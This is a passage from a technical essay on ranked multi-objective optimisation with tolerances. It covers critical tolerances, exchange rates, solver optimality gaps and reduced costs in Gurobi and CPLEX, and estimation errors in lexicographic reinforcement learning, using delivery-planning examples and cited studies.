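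Every tolerance, however small, causes a complete reversal on some segment like this. If $\varepsilon$ were one millionth, Gurobi's default absolute tolerance would be enough to cause one. The mixtures of Diana and colleagues' two classifiers also form a line segment, so they are a stable set. Reducing the tolerance there from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points reduces the rise in the third error from 25 percentage points to 2.5, which is still 250 times the tolerance.

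The practical effect therefore depends on how steeply the lower levels respond, which varies by problem and is hard to predict from the size of the top tolerance. A company can measure this response by solving the problem once with zero tolerances and once with the tolerances it intends to use, then comparing the results at every level.

### A guarantee for any number of levels

A theorem in *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict all this. It shows that, for the sorted ranking, the final result is approximately optimal regardless of the number of objectives, even when the solver can only find approximate answers at each stage. If the solver is within 10% of the best value at every stage, the final result is within about 11%. If the solver's error is at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at every stage, the final error is also at most $\varepsilon$.

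The theorem is compatible with the examples because Hartman and colleagues measure closeness differently. By their definition, a result fails only if some other option is at least as good on the first $k-1$ sorted scores and better on the $k$-th by more than the allowed error. They therefore compare the third score only with options that do at least as well on the first two, and the strict solution may not be one of these.

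Abernethy and colleagues illustrate the difference with three options. With an allowed error of 0.1, the options are:

| Option | Sorted scores | Close to the strict scores at every level | Close in Hartman and colleagues' sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 9.9 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.9, 5, 5 | No | Yes |

Option 1 is the lexicographic maximum. Each of option 2's scores is 0.1 lower. Option 3 has the same smallest score as option 2 and a much better second score, but its largest score is 5 instead of 10, the same kind of third-level loss as in the energy example.

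Hartman and colleagues rejected the level-by-level comparison. Suppose the strict solution has scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the allowed error is 10%. An option with 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 would then count as nearly optimal, even if another option had 0.9, 1,000 and 1,000. They also rejected the tolerant version with relative tolerances, which finds the best second score after relaxing the first by 10%, requires the result to come within 10% of that, and so on down. This rule can exclude the strict solution itself. In the example, the second score must be at least 900, but the strict solution's is only 2. They wanted a definition of "approximately optimal" that always includes the exact optimum.

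Henzinger and colleagues prove a related theorem about what the tolerant version does guarantee. An option is a possible result, for some choice of tolerances up to $\varepsilon$, exactly when every alternative that improves one level by more than $\varepsilon$ makes some higher level worse. Their theorem is about sorted scores, but the guarantee also holds for a fixed ranking. If an alternative improved one level without making any higher level worse, it would have passed every earlier stage along with the result, so the result could be at most $\varepsilon$ behind it at that level.

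A more reassuring requirement would also set a minimum size for the harm to the higher level, so that a trivial loss at the top could not justify a large one below. Henzinger and colleagues show that sometimes no option meets this requirement. Their example has a threshold of 0.04 and, in effect, four options for two groups, with benefits sorted from the worst-off up: (0, 0.74), (0.02, 0.66), (0.04, 0.58) and (0.06, 0.5). Each of the last three fails because the option before it gives the second group 0.08 more and the worst-off group only 0.02 less. The first fails because the last gives the worst-off group 0.06 more. The four delivery plans rule one another out in the same circular way.

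Plan B passes the weaker test because the only way to use 100 points less energy is to switch to plan A, which adds 10 points of lateness. The test rules out waste at every level, but it does not keep energy near its value in the strict solution. A company that wants to do so needs a separate limit on energy, measured from that value.

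## When a lower objective takes over

With a large enough tolerance on the top objective, the second objective can reach the value it would have without any ranking. The smallest tolerance that permits this is the critical tolerance. To find it, take the options that minimise $f_2$ over the whole set $S_0$, pick the one with the lowest $f_1$, and measure how far that loss is above the best value at the top:

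$$\delta^* = \min\{f_1(x) : x \text{ minimises } f_2 \text{ over } S_0\} - z_1.$$

The first term is the value of $f_1$ that the strict method gives when the two objectives swap ranks. A designer can therefore calculate $\delta^*$ by running the strict method twice, once in each order.

Among the four delivery plans, the lowest lateness is 20, which Q, R and S share. Q has the lowest injury score of those three, at 110, and the lowest of all four plans is 100. The critical tolerance is therefore 10, which is what the company granted. Its plan is now as punctual as if it had never ranked injuries above lateness, even though 10 points may have seemed a modest concession.

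For the company that divides 40 staff hours between maintaining its vans and extra deliveries, the critical tolerance is 15 breakdowns a year. The company needs 30 delivery hours to have no late parcels, and with the other 10 hours on maintenance it has 20 breakdowns a year, compared with a minimum of 5. Minimising late parcels alone could give the wrong answer, because a solver might return a plan with 30 delivery hours, 10 idle hours and 25 breakdowns, which would suggest a critical tolerance of 20. The same problem can affect what Miettinen calls a payoff table, which lists the values of all the objectives at the minimum of each one. With two objectives, the table gives the critical tolerance directly, but only if the second objective has a single optimum.

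Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, recommend the critical tolerance as a setting. They study machines whose designers overlooked some harm, such as a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room. The task ranks above avoiding side effects. Their algorithm finds the best expected reward for the task, then solves the problem again with every action that causes a side effect forbidden. It uses the difference between the two expected rewards as the tolerance. If the robot can't finish the task without side effects, the algorithm returns infinity, and the user has to choose a tolerance.

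In that ranking, the critical tolerance is how much of the top objective must be given up to keep the rug clean, so a designer may be happy to allow it. If the top objective is a safety rule and the second is speed, the rule no longer slows the work at all once the tolerance reaches its critical value.

### Below the critical tolerance

In a convex problem, any tolerance below the critical one leads to a loss exactly equal to that tolerance. A problem is convex if the set of options is convex and both losses are convex functions, meaning that an option partway between two others has a loss no higher than the corresponding weighted average of theirs.

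The proof is short. Take a tolerance $\delta < \delta^*$, and let $\hat x$ minimise $f_2$ among the options with $f_1 \le z_1 + \delta$. Suppose that $\hat x$ leaves some of the tolerance unused, so $f_1(\hat x) < z_1 + \delta$. Let $y$ be an option that minimises $f_2$ over the whole set. Since $\delta$ is below the critical tolerance, every such option exceeds the limit on $f_1$. So $\hat x$ is not one of them, and $f_2(y) < f_2(\hat x)$. Now move a small fraction $t$ of the way from $\hat x$ to $y$. By convexity, the new option has

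$$f_1 \le (1-t)f_1(\hat x) + t f_1(y), \qquad f_2 \le (1-t)f_2(\hat x) + t f_2(y) < f_2(\hat x).$$

If $t$ is small enough, the new option is still within the limit on $f_1$. It also has a lower $f_2$ than $\hat x$, which contradicts the choice of $\hat x$.

Convexity also guarantees a minimum gain for the second objective. An option a third of the way from the strict solution to the best $y$ raises the top loss by at most a third of $\delta^*$ and achieves at least a third of the possible improvement in $f_2$. The same holds for any fraction. In the van example, a tolerance of 5 is a third of the critical tolerance and reduces late parcels from 120 to 80, a third of the way to zero.

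The last part of a tolerance may achieve much less than the first. If $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = (1-x)^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the critical tolerance is 1. Raising the tolerance from 0.9 to 1 worsens the top objective by a tenth of its range and improves the second by only a hundredth of its range, but the method still uses the whole tolerance. Saisubramanian and colleagues point this out about their own approach. In their example, raising the tolerance from 25% to 50% of the best expected reward reduces the expected penalty for side effects by 3. For comparison, a single mild side effect has a penalty of 5 in their experiments. They accept that such a trade "may be undesirable" in many problems, and their algorithm doesn't try to improve it.

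An agent that has to divide its total tolerance among many decisions may not use all of it. Wray and colleagues keep the total loss within $\delta$ by letting each decision lose at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the total tolerance is 10, each decision may lose 0.5. The agent then can't take a single detour that loses 2, even if the total loss would still be far below 10. Miura and colleagues object that this rule excludes too many actions, and cite earlier work showing that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one within the total tolerance. Under this rule, the second objective may not reach its optimum even when the total tolerance equals the critical one.

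### The exchange rate

Let $v(\delta)$ be the lowest value of $f_2$ that a tolerance of $\delta$ permits. The exchange rate is the speed at which this value falls as the tolerance grows,

$$\lambda = -v'(\delta).$$

$\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit on $f_1$. In a convex problem, the tolerant solution also minimises the weighted sum $f_2 + \lambda f_1$.

To see why, note that $v$ is a convex function when the problem is convex, so its tangent at $\delta$ never rises above the curve. Any option $x$ has a top loss of $z_1 + u$ for some $u \ge 0$, and therefore

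$$f_2(x) \ge v(u) \ge v(\delta) - \lambda(u - \delta).$$

Adding $\lambda f_1(x) = \lambda(z_1 + u)$ to both ends gives

$$f_2(x) + \lambda f_1(x) \ge v(\delta) + \lambda(z_1 + \delta).$$

The right-hand side is the weighted sum for the tolerant solution, so no option has a lower weighted sum. If $v$ has a corner at $\delta$, several tangents touch it there, and each gives a valid weight. Miettinen states the general result that, in a convex problem with any number of objectives, an option that minimises one objective subject to limits on the others also minimises some weighted sum of them all.

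For example, let $f_1(x) = x^2$ and $f_2(x) = 1 - x$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The top objective is best at $x = 0$ and the second at $x = 1$, where $f_1$ is 1, so the critical tolerance is 1. A tolerance of $\delta$ permits values of $x$ up to $\sqrt{\delta}$, and the method chooses $x = \sqrt{\delta}$. So $v(\delta) = 1 - \sqrt{\delta}$, and the exchange rate is $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{\delta})$.

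| Tolerance | $x$ | Second loss | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.56 |

Both losses range from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 1% of the top objective's range lets the second objective improve by 10% of its own range, and a tolerance of 25% lets it improve by 50%. The weighted sum $1 - x + 5x^2$ is lowest at $x = 0.1$, which confirms the exchange rate.

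As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the exchange rate grows without limit. No finite weight reproduces the strict solution, because for any $\lambda$ the weighted sum $1 - x + \lambda x^2$ is lower slightly to the right of zero than at zero. This example shows that suitable weights need not exist for curved problems, although Miettinen mentions proofs that they exist for linear problems and several discrete ones.

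Some researchers regard solutions with unlimited exchange rates as defective. Marler and Arora give Geoffrion's definition of a properly Pareto optimal solution, in which the gain in each objective is at most a fixed multiple of the loss in some other. The strict solution at $x = 0$ fails this test, because a move to $x = 0.001$ gains 1,000 times as much as it loses. Any positive tolerance in this example gives a solution that passes. This favours small tolerances, since the first small loss in the top-priority objective brings the largest gain per unit lost.

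### One tolerance, different weights

When a designer sets a tolerance, the weight is determined by the shape of both objectives, not chosen by the designer, and it changes if the stakes at the second level change. The next table compares a tolerance of 0.01 with a fixed weight of 5. The top loss is still $x^2$, but the second loss is $s(1-x)$, so a larger $s$ means more is at stake.

| Stakes $s$ | Top loss with the tolerance | Exchange rate with the tolerance | Top loss with the fixed weight |
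|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 1 |

With the tolerance, the top objective loses 0.01 whether the second gains 0.0001 or 100. With the weight, the loss is close to zero when the second objective can gain only a little, and reaches its maximum when the possible gain is large. A tolerance therefore limits the loss but accepts any gain in exchange, however small, while a weight sets a minimum gain per unit of loss but doesn't limit the total loss.

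Some learning methods find the weight automatically. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost of its behaviour within a budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule for adjusting the weight on cost,

$$\lambda \leftarrow [\lambda + \eta(J_C - d)]_+,$$

where $J_C$ is the agent's current expected cost, $d$ is the budget, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the plus sign means that a negative result becomes zero. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

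Suppose the cost is $x^2$, the other loss is $1 - x$ and the budget is 0.01. The agent starts with weight $\lambda = 0$ and picks $x = 1$, which costs 100 times the budget. The weight then rises. If it overshoots 5, the cost drops below the budget and the weight falls back. The weight can settle only if the agent uses the whole budget, or if the weight is zero and the cost is within the budget, in which case the budget is at least the critical tolerance. The designer doesn't choose the value 5 but can look it up after training.

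*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares a limit on risk, a weight on risk and strict order, using an agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe region. The two quantities to minimise are path length and risk, which is the portion of the path inside the region. Strict order and a risk limit of zero both give the safest path. If the direct route crosses the region, a limit above zero lets the agent take a shortcut through part of it, and the agent will usually lengthen that shortcut until its risk reaches the limit.

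### Using a tolerance by choosing at random

A company with only a few plans may be unable to use its whole tolerance unless it can choose between them at random. With a tolerance of 9 on injuries, the delivery company has to keep plan P. But if the limit applies to the average injury score, the company can use Q on 90% of days and P on the rest. Its average injury score is then 109, and its average lateness falls from 50 to 23.

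Allowing random choice makes the problem convex, because the average losses of a mixture lie on a straight line between the losses of the options it combines. The proof above then applies, so a randomising method fully uses any tolerance below the critical one. For example, in Miura and colleagues' two-route problem, a tolerance of 0.3 leads the agent to take the route with the top-level loss on 30% of trips.

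In that example, if $p$ is the probability of taking the costly route, the expected losses are $p$ at the top and $1-p$ at the second level. The critical tolerance is 1 and the exchange rate is 1 all the way. A weighted sum is

$$1 - p + \lambda p.$$

The agent never takes the costly route if the weight is above 1 and always takes it if the weight is below 1. At exactly 1, every probability of taking it gives the same weighted sum. The tolerant solution therefore minimises a weighted sum, as the theory predicts, but the weight alone does not determine why the probability should be 0.3 rather than 0 or 1.

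Miura and colleagues conclude that methods restricted to deterministic policies, including ordinary weighted sums, can't find the best policy in such problems. They add that deterministic policies can still be useful when people need to understand what the system will do. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

### Options with gaps between them

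When the company can't mix the options, the critical tolerance is defined the same way, but the results for convex problems no longer hold. Here are three more delivery plans.

| Plan | Injuries | Lateness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 6 |
| F | 10 | 0 |

The critical tolerance is 10. A tolerance of 7 leads to plan E, which leaves 2 points unused. A tolerance of 5, half the critical one, achieves only 40% of the possible reduction in lateness. The second loss now falls in jumps, and its slope is zero between them, so the exchange rate can't be used to predict what a slightly larger tolerance would achieve.

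No weight leads to plan E either. With a weight of $\lambda$ on injuries, the weighted sums are 10 for D, $6 + 5\lambda$ for E and $10\lambda$ for F. E matches or beats D only if $\lambda$ is at most 0.8, and matches or beats F only if $\lambda$ is at least 1.2. If the company could mix plans, it would never want E, because alternating daily between D and F gives averages of 5 and 5, compared with 6 and 5 for E.

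Wray and colleagues prove that some policies based on a ranking match no set of weights, but for a different reason. Every tolerance in their proof is zero, and the mismatch comes from reversing the ranking between situations. In their example, an agent can stay or leave in each of four situations. The first reward ranks higher in two of them and the second reward ranks higher in the other two, and the ranked policy is to stay in all four. To stay in the first two, an agent with a weighted sum must give the first reward a weight of exactly 1/3 and have a suitable rule for breaking ties. To stay in the other two, the weight must be exactly 2/3, so no single weight produces the ranked policy.

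A jump can also produce a different kind of solution. In an experiment in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a robot can take an upper corridor, which gives slightly more clearance from the obstacles, or a lower one, which is shorter. Clearance ranks first and path length second. One of the two sets of weights tested produced paths of widely varying length, and the other made the planner favour the lower corridor at the expense of clearance. A planner with a tolerance stayed close to the strict solution, but only because the tolerance was smaller than the difference in clearance between the corridors. With a tolerance larger than that difference, the lower corridor would become admissible, and the planner would switch to it if it searched thoroughly enough.

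### Which of the lower objectives benefits

With more than two levels, all the lower objectives share the top objective's tolerance. The second objective uses it first, and the others can use only what the second leaves or what the second's own tolerance frees.

Suppose the van company adds a third objective, reducing complaints about dirty vans. With no cleaning, it gets 50 complaints a year, and each weekly hour of cleaning prevents 5 of them. Maintenance, deliveries and cleaning now share the 40 hours.

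| Tolerance on breakdowns | Tolerance on late parcels | Hours (maintenance, deliveries, cleaning) | Breakdowns | Late parcels | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 30, 10, 0 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 30, 8, 2 | 10 | 88 | 40 |
| 18 | 0 | 4, 30, 6 | 23 | 0 | 20 |

In the first row, deliveries take all 10 hours that the tolerance frees, and the third objective has no effect. In the second row, a tolerance of 8 late parcels frees 2 of those hours for cleaning. Each extra breakdown is worth 8 late parcels, so this tolerance corresponds to one of the 5 extra breakdowns. In general, a small tolerance at level 2 releases roughly $\delta_2/\lambda$ of the top tolerance for level 3, where $\lambda$ is the exchange rate between the first two levels. If $\lambda$ is high, level 3 gets very little of the top tolerance.

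In the third row, the tolerance is 3 above the critical value of 15. The company can avoid all late parcels and still allow 3 more breakdowns, which frees 6 hours for cleaning. Raising the tolerance above the critical value is therefore useful if it improves another objective.

The order of the lower objectives greatly affects their results, but not the limit on the top objective. If the company ranked complaints above late parcels and kept the tolerance of 5 on breakdowns, all 10 hours would go to cleaning. Complaints would fall to zero and late parcels would stay at 120. There would be 10 breakdowns under either order.

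This can put a safety objective in a weak position. Miura and colleagues use a simulated car race that ranks time first, changes of velocity second and entering unsafe places third. With a tolerance on time, the method first looks for a smoother drive. Unless the smoothest route is also safe, the method can use extra time to avoid unsafe places only if the smoother drive leaves some time over or smoothness has its own tolerance. The car may even do worse on safety than under strict order.

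### Whether the designer agreed to the trade

A defender of tolerances can say that this is intended. Tolerances are optional, and a company that accepts 10 extra points on injuries has declared every plan within that limit acceptable. If lateness ranks next, the method should use those 10 points to reduce it. The loss can't exceed what the company agreed to, whereas a weight sets no such limit.

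This is convincing when the tolerance covers only differences too small to detect, or when the company is indifferent between 100 and 110. It is less convincing when the company would accept 10 more points only in return for something worthwhile, because a tolerance cannot express that condition. Marler and Arora note that people who state their preferences in advance must put numbers on them before seeing which results are available.

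Miettinen distinguishes the trade-off rate from the marginal rate of substitution. The trade-off rate is how much one objective improves as another gets worse. It comes from the problem, so "the decision maker cannot affect it". The marginal rate of substitution is how much improvement the decision maker would demand in return for that loss. The two rates are equal at a smooth best compromise, but a tolerance can leave them far apart. Someone who sets the tolerance without knowing the trade-off rate could make them equal only by luck.

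The company can check the rate before choosing a tolerance by solving the problem with several tolerances and recording the results. For the vans, each extra breakdown a year reduces late parcels by 8 a week, up to the critical tolerance of 15. If the company requires a reduction of at least 10 late parcels a week per extra breakdown, it should grant no tolerance. If it would accept a reduction of 5, it should allow all 15 extra breakdowns, and a tolerance of only 5 breakdowns is too small.

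A company that can answer this question is partway to choosing a weight, but judging one trade with known results is easier than choosing a weight for trades nobody has seen. The check is much harder for an automated system that applies the same tolerance in thousands of situations, because the exchange rate may differ in each one and nobody will look at them all. In such a system, approving a maximum loss is little evidence that the individual trades are worth making.

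## Losses nobody granted: solver gaps and estimation errors

Every limit so far has started from the exact value of $z_1$, the best value at the top level. In large problems the company often has only an approximation, because a solver may stop before it finds the best plan and a learning agent works from estimates. An error in $z_1$ moves the limit, so the top objective can lose more than its tolerance.

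### Gaps in integer programmes

In an integer programme, some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of vans. As the solver searches for better solutions, it also proves a lower bound, a value that no solution can beat. The optimality gap is the difference between the best solution found and this bound. Rust Digger, a site with documentation for software packages, defines the relative gap as that difference divided by the value of the best solution found. The solver stops once the gap is below a threshold and reports its solution as optimal. With a threshold of 0.5%, it may return a plan with an injury score of 100 when the best possible score is 99.5.

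Suppose the solver measures the tolerance from the solution it found, and that solution is 0.5% above the true minimum. A tolerance of 10% then gives a limit of $1.005 \times 1.10 = 1.1055$ times the true minimum, so the top objective can end up 10.55% above it.

Gurobi's starting point can be higher than the solution it found. Write $s$ for the value of that solution, $b$ for the lower bound, and $g$ and $a$ for the relative and absolute gap thresholds. For a loss to be minimised, Gurobi's manual gives the reference value as

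$$B = \max\{s,\; b + g|s|,\; b + a\},$$

and the solver adds the tolerance to $B$. If the solver stops because the relative gap is small enough, then $s - b \le g|s|$, so the second term is at least $s$. Even if the solver has proved that its solution is exactly optimal, so that $b = s$, the reference is still higher than $s$ by the full gap threshold. The lower objectives can therefore use the gap as extra tolerance when the top-level solution has no error at all.

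For a positive loss and a negligible absolute gap, $B$ is at most $z_1/(1-g)$. With a relative tolerance $\rho$, the limit is then at most $z_1(1+\rho)/(1-g)$, which allows these losses:

| Gap threshold | No tolerance | Tolerance of 1% | Tolerance of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10.01% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 1.51% | 10.55% |
| 5% | 5.26% | 6.32% | 15.79% |

The gap matters most when the tolerance is small, as it tends to be for a safety rule. If a company has a gap threshold of 0.5% and wants to lose at most 10% in total, it should enter a tolerance of 9.45%.

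If the solver runs out of time before the gap reaches the threshold, the gap can still be far above it. Suppose the best possible injury score is 100 but the solver has only reached 115 when it stops. The reference is then 115, and a tolerance of 10 points allows scores up to 125.

The solver gap on the top objective counts against it only once, however many objectives are ranked below it. Gurobi's slides show the same limit on the first objective in the second and third passes, so the gap is not added again in the third.

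In *Multi-objective optimization - objective degradation*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, a user tried to rule out any loss by setting both tolerances to $10^{-10}$. The gap threshold was 0.5%, and the first objective still rose from 2021.126 to 2023.342 (0.11%) in the second pass. Gurobi's staff replied that the loss depends mainly on the gap settings and that the tolerances can only relax the limit further. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.5% could have allowed a rise of about 10, well above the actual 2.2. The rise shrank when the user lowered the threshold to 0.001%.

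An edition of Gurobi's manual says that later objectives will not worsen earlier ones, "subject to the user-given ending gap conditions", but a user who enters a tolerance of almost zero could easily overlook that qualification.

Gaps can also lead to wasteful plans. In another thread, *Multi-objective optimization*, a user increased the absolute gap and Gurobi returned solutions that were not Pareto optimal. Staff confirmed that this was intended. If the last pass stops slightly short of the best value, another plan may have the same losses at the higher levels and a smaller loss at the last level.

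The simplest remedy is a tighter gap for the top objective, though this lengthens the search. According to AIMMS, CPLEX users can give each pass its own gap and time limit, so the stricter setting need not slow the passes for minor objectives.

### Reduced costs in linear programmes

A linear programme has continuous variables, linear constraints and a linear objective. Solvers can usually find its optimum almost exactly, so the solver gap is not a concern. But for linear programmes, Gurobi and CPLEX don't limit the higher-priority objectives directly, and the tolerance the user enters has a different meaning.

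At the optimum of a linear programme, many variables are at one of their bounds, often zero. The reduced cost of such a variable is the rate at which the objective gets worse as the variable moves away from its bound and the others adjust to satisfy the constraints. After each pass, the solver fixes every variable whose reduced cost is above the absolute tolerance. IBM's *Solving multiple objective problems* describes this method for CPLEX and says it is typically faster than adding a constraint. Both solvers ignore the relative tolerance.

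If the solver fixed every variable with a nonzero reduced cost, the objective could not get worse. But according to Gurobi, this would probably fix almost all the variables and leave later objectives no room to improve, so the tolerance exempts variables with a small reduced cost.

Luiz, in *Apparent bug using degradation in hierarchical multi objectives*, another thread on Gurobi's forum, gives a tiny example. The first objective is to minimise $x + y$ and the second is to minimise $x$, where

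$$2x + y \ge 10, \qquad 0 \le x, y \le 50.$$

The first pass gives $(5, 0)$, with a total of 5. Luiz set a tolerance of 1 and expected $(4, 2)$, with a total of 6. Gurobi returned $(0, 10)$, with a total of 10, so the first objective fell by 5, five times its tolerance.

To see why, let $w = 2x + y - 10$ be the amount by which a solution exceeds the constraint. Then

$$x + y = 5 + 0.5y + 0.5w.$$

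Raising $y$ by 1 lets $x$ fall by 0.5, so the total rises by 0.5, which is the reduced cost of $y$. This is below the tolerance of 1, so the solver leaves $y$ free. The second pass then raises $y$ by 10, which raises the total by 5. The total can rise by more than 1 because the tolerance limits only the increase per unit of $y$, not the number of units.

| Number entered | Result with a limit on $x + y$ | Result with reduced costs |
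|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (4.6, 0.8), total 5.4 | (5, 0), total 5 |
| 1 | (4, 2), total 6 | (0, 10), total 10 |
| 5 | (0, 10), total 10 | (0, 10), total 10 |

Adding priority levels can also increase the loss under this method. Suppose a third objective maximises $y$. The second pass fixes $x$ at 0 but leaves $y$ free, so the third pass can raise $y$ to 50, and the first objective loses 45. With a true limit of 6 on $x + y$ and no tolerance on the second objective, the solution would have stayed at $(4, 2)$.

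The van company would have the same problem. Moving an hour from maintenance to deliveries adds half a breakdown a year, so the reduced cost is 0.5. If the company enters its tolerance of 5 breakdowns, the solver fixes no variables, and the second pass moves 30 hours to deliveries, which adds at least 15 breakdowns. If it enters 0.4, all 40 hours stay in maintenance. No tolerance produces the plan the company wanted, with 30 hours of maintenance and 10 of deliveries.

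In *Hierarchical Optimization Tolerance Issue*, Eike reports a similar jump in a model that minimises the cost of grid electricity and then the peak load. Changing the relative tolerance had no effect. Any absolute tolerance above 0.0001 raised the cost from about 88.52 to 89.34 and let the second objective reach its optimum. A tolerance just above 0.0001 therefore produced a loss about 8,000 times its own size and had the same effect as a critical tolerance.

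Gurobi's manual says that users cannot work out the possible loss from the number they enter, and warns that large values can allow a loss of any size. It suggests adding a dummy binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1 and affects nothing else, so that the solver treats the model as an integer programme and limits the higher objectives directly. AIMMS recommends the same for CPLEX. Gurobi warns that this can take much longer, though Eike found that a dummy variable sped up a version with hand-written constraints. With the dummy variable, the gap also matters again, because the solver measures from $B$. A user can avoid both problems by running the stages one at a time and adding each limit as an ordinary constraint, which keeps the problem linear.

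### Errors in learned values

A solver reports its lower bound, so a company can calculate how much it might lose because of the gap, but a learning agent usually has no such bound. The agent estimates the long-run result of each action from experience, and errors in those estimates may lead it to keep the wrong actions even if it applies the tolerance perfectly.

Suppose each estimate $\hat f_1(x)$ is within $e$ of the true loss $f_1(x)$, and the method keeps the options whose estimates are within $\delta$ of the lowest estimate. Let $x^*$ be the option with the lowest true loss, $z_1$. Any option $x$ that the method keeps satisfies

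$$f_1(x) \le \hat f_1(x) + e \le \hat f_1(x^*) + \delta + e \le z_1 + \delta + 2e.$$

The error counts twice because the method may overestimate the loss of the best option and underestimate that of a worse one. By similar reasoning, the method is certain to keep an option only if its true loss is at most $z_1 + \delta - 2e$. If its true loss lies between these two values, whether it is kept depends on the errors.

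For example, the delivery company has a tolerance of 10 on injuries but has to estimate the injury scores, with errors of up to 6 points. It knows the other scores exactly.

| Plan | True injuries | First set of estimates | Second set of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 105 | 96 |
| Q | 110 | 110 | 112 |
| R | 120 | 114 | 120 |
| S | 130 | 130 | 130 |

With the first estimates, the limit is 115, so P, Q and R pass. The company chooses R because it ties with Q on lateness and uses less energy. The true loss is 20 points, twice the tolerance. With the second estimates, the limit is 106, and only P passes. With accurate scores, the company would have chosen Q.

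If an agent makes such errors at every step, the losses accumulate just as they would with a tolerance on each decision. Skalse and colleagues' limit of $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ becomes $(\delta + 2e)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of 0.01, an agent with no tolerance could lose up to 2.

The problem is harder to correct if the agent can't test its actions. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn only from recorded data, for uses such as driving, where experiments could be dangerous. It notes that errors in the estimated costs and values can lead to policies that break the safety limit or are too cautious.

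Errors at the top also affect the levels below, because each level chooses from the options left by the levels above. With exact values, the second objective can be worse than under strict order by at most its own tolerance, $\delta_2$. With estimates, it can lose at most $\delta_2 + 2e$, provided the top tolerance is at least $2e$. If the top tolerance is smaller, the method may discard the strict solution at the first stage, and the second objective can then lose any amount.

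### How much tolerance a learner needs

A learner therefore needs some tolerance even if its designer wants strict order. Like Nefedov's concessions, it stops small errors from breaking ties that the second objective should decide.

If each estimate can be off by up to $e$, the tolerance must be at least $2e$ to guarantee that exact ties are kept, and the true loss can then reach $4e$. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) filters learned values in this way, with a tolerance of 0.3 in its worked example. This protects ties if the estimates are accurate to within 0.15, but it could also let through an action that is worse by 0.6.

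Skalse and colleagues require the tolerance $\delta$ to be smaller than every nonzero gap between action values, which is enough once the estimates have converged. While the estimates can still be off by up to $e$, keeping all the ties and excluding everything else requires $\delta$ to be at least $2e$ and the smallest nonzero gap to be greater than $\delta + 2e$, so the gap must be greater than $4e$. An agent whose estimates are accurate to within 0.01 therefore can't be sure of distinguishing a real difference of 0.03 from a tie.

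Skalse and colleagues warn that a tolerance that starts large and shrinks as the estimates improve must not shrink faster than the errors. If it does, the agent may treat one of two tied actions as worse and leave it out when learning about the lower rewards, and this can continue forever. For example, if errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, they are about 0.01 after 10,000 steps. A tolerance of $1/t$ would by then be 0.0001, while a tolerance of $1/t^{1/4}$ would still be 0.1.

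They recommend reducing the tolerance very slowly. They conjecture that linking its decrease to how fast the estimates change could give a formal guarantee, but they did not pursue this because it would require extra computation and theory. They also suggest storing the values at low precision, so that similar values round to the same number. This doesn't protect every tie, because two almost equal values can lie on either side of a rounding boundary.

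With a constant tolerance, the policy may never settle. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an action whose value is exactly at the limit, so that small changes in the estimates repeatedly admit and exclude it. They think this is unlikely, but plan Q is such a case, because its injury score of 110 is exactly the company's limit.

*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier lexicographic methods because their thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards, so designers need prior knowledge and repeated tuning to set them. It proposes adjusting the policy directly, without such thresholds.

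In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) measure how much performance on the top objective falls in practice. Their agents must finish a task as fast as possible and, subject to that, make as few decisions as possible. They can reduce the number of decisions by committing to wait for several steps at a time. The tolerance in the cooking and coffee tasks is 0.001, so that small errors don't rule out the best action. The table compares these agents with agents that optimise only for speed and cannot commit to waiting. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

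| Task | Steps, ranked | Steps, speed only | Decisions, ranked | Decisions, speed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook one soup | 33.0 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| Cook a slower soup | 51.0 | 51.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Cook two soups | 69.0 | 69.0 | 64.2 | 69.0 |
| Make coffee | 45.5 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| Win a point at Pong | 94.4 | 94.0 | 46.9 | 94.0 |

In the cooking tasks, the ranked agents were no slower than agents trained for speed alone. In the coffee task, they were 0.7 steps slower and made no fewer decisions. The tolerance can't explain this difference, because 0.001 on each of about 45 decisions allows a total loss of only about 0.05 steps. Some of the difference may be chance, since results varied by a similar amount between training runs. But none of the learners reached the best possible time of 41 steps. The ranked agents took 4.5 steps more than that, about 100 times what the tolerance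 allows, and the agents trained only for speed missed it by almost as much.

Watson and colleagues also trained agents on weighted sums. In the coffee task, a weight of 0.5 on decisions gave 45.4 steps and 41.0 decisions, slightly better than the ranked agents on both objectives. In Pong, a weight of 1 gave 94.2 steps and 26.5 decisions, also better on both. The ranked method's advantage is that it doesn't require a search for a suitable weight. Watson and colleagues report only one tolerance for the coffee task, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have saved more decisions by absorbing more of the error.

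## Designs that cap the total loss of the top rule

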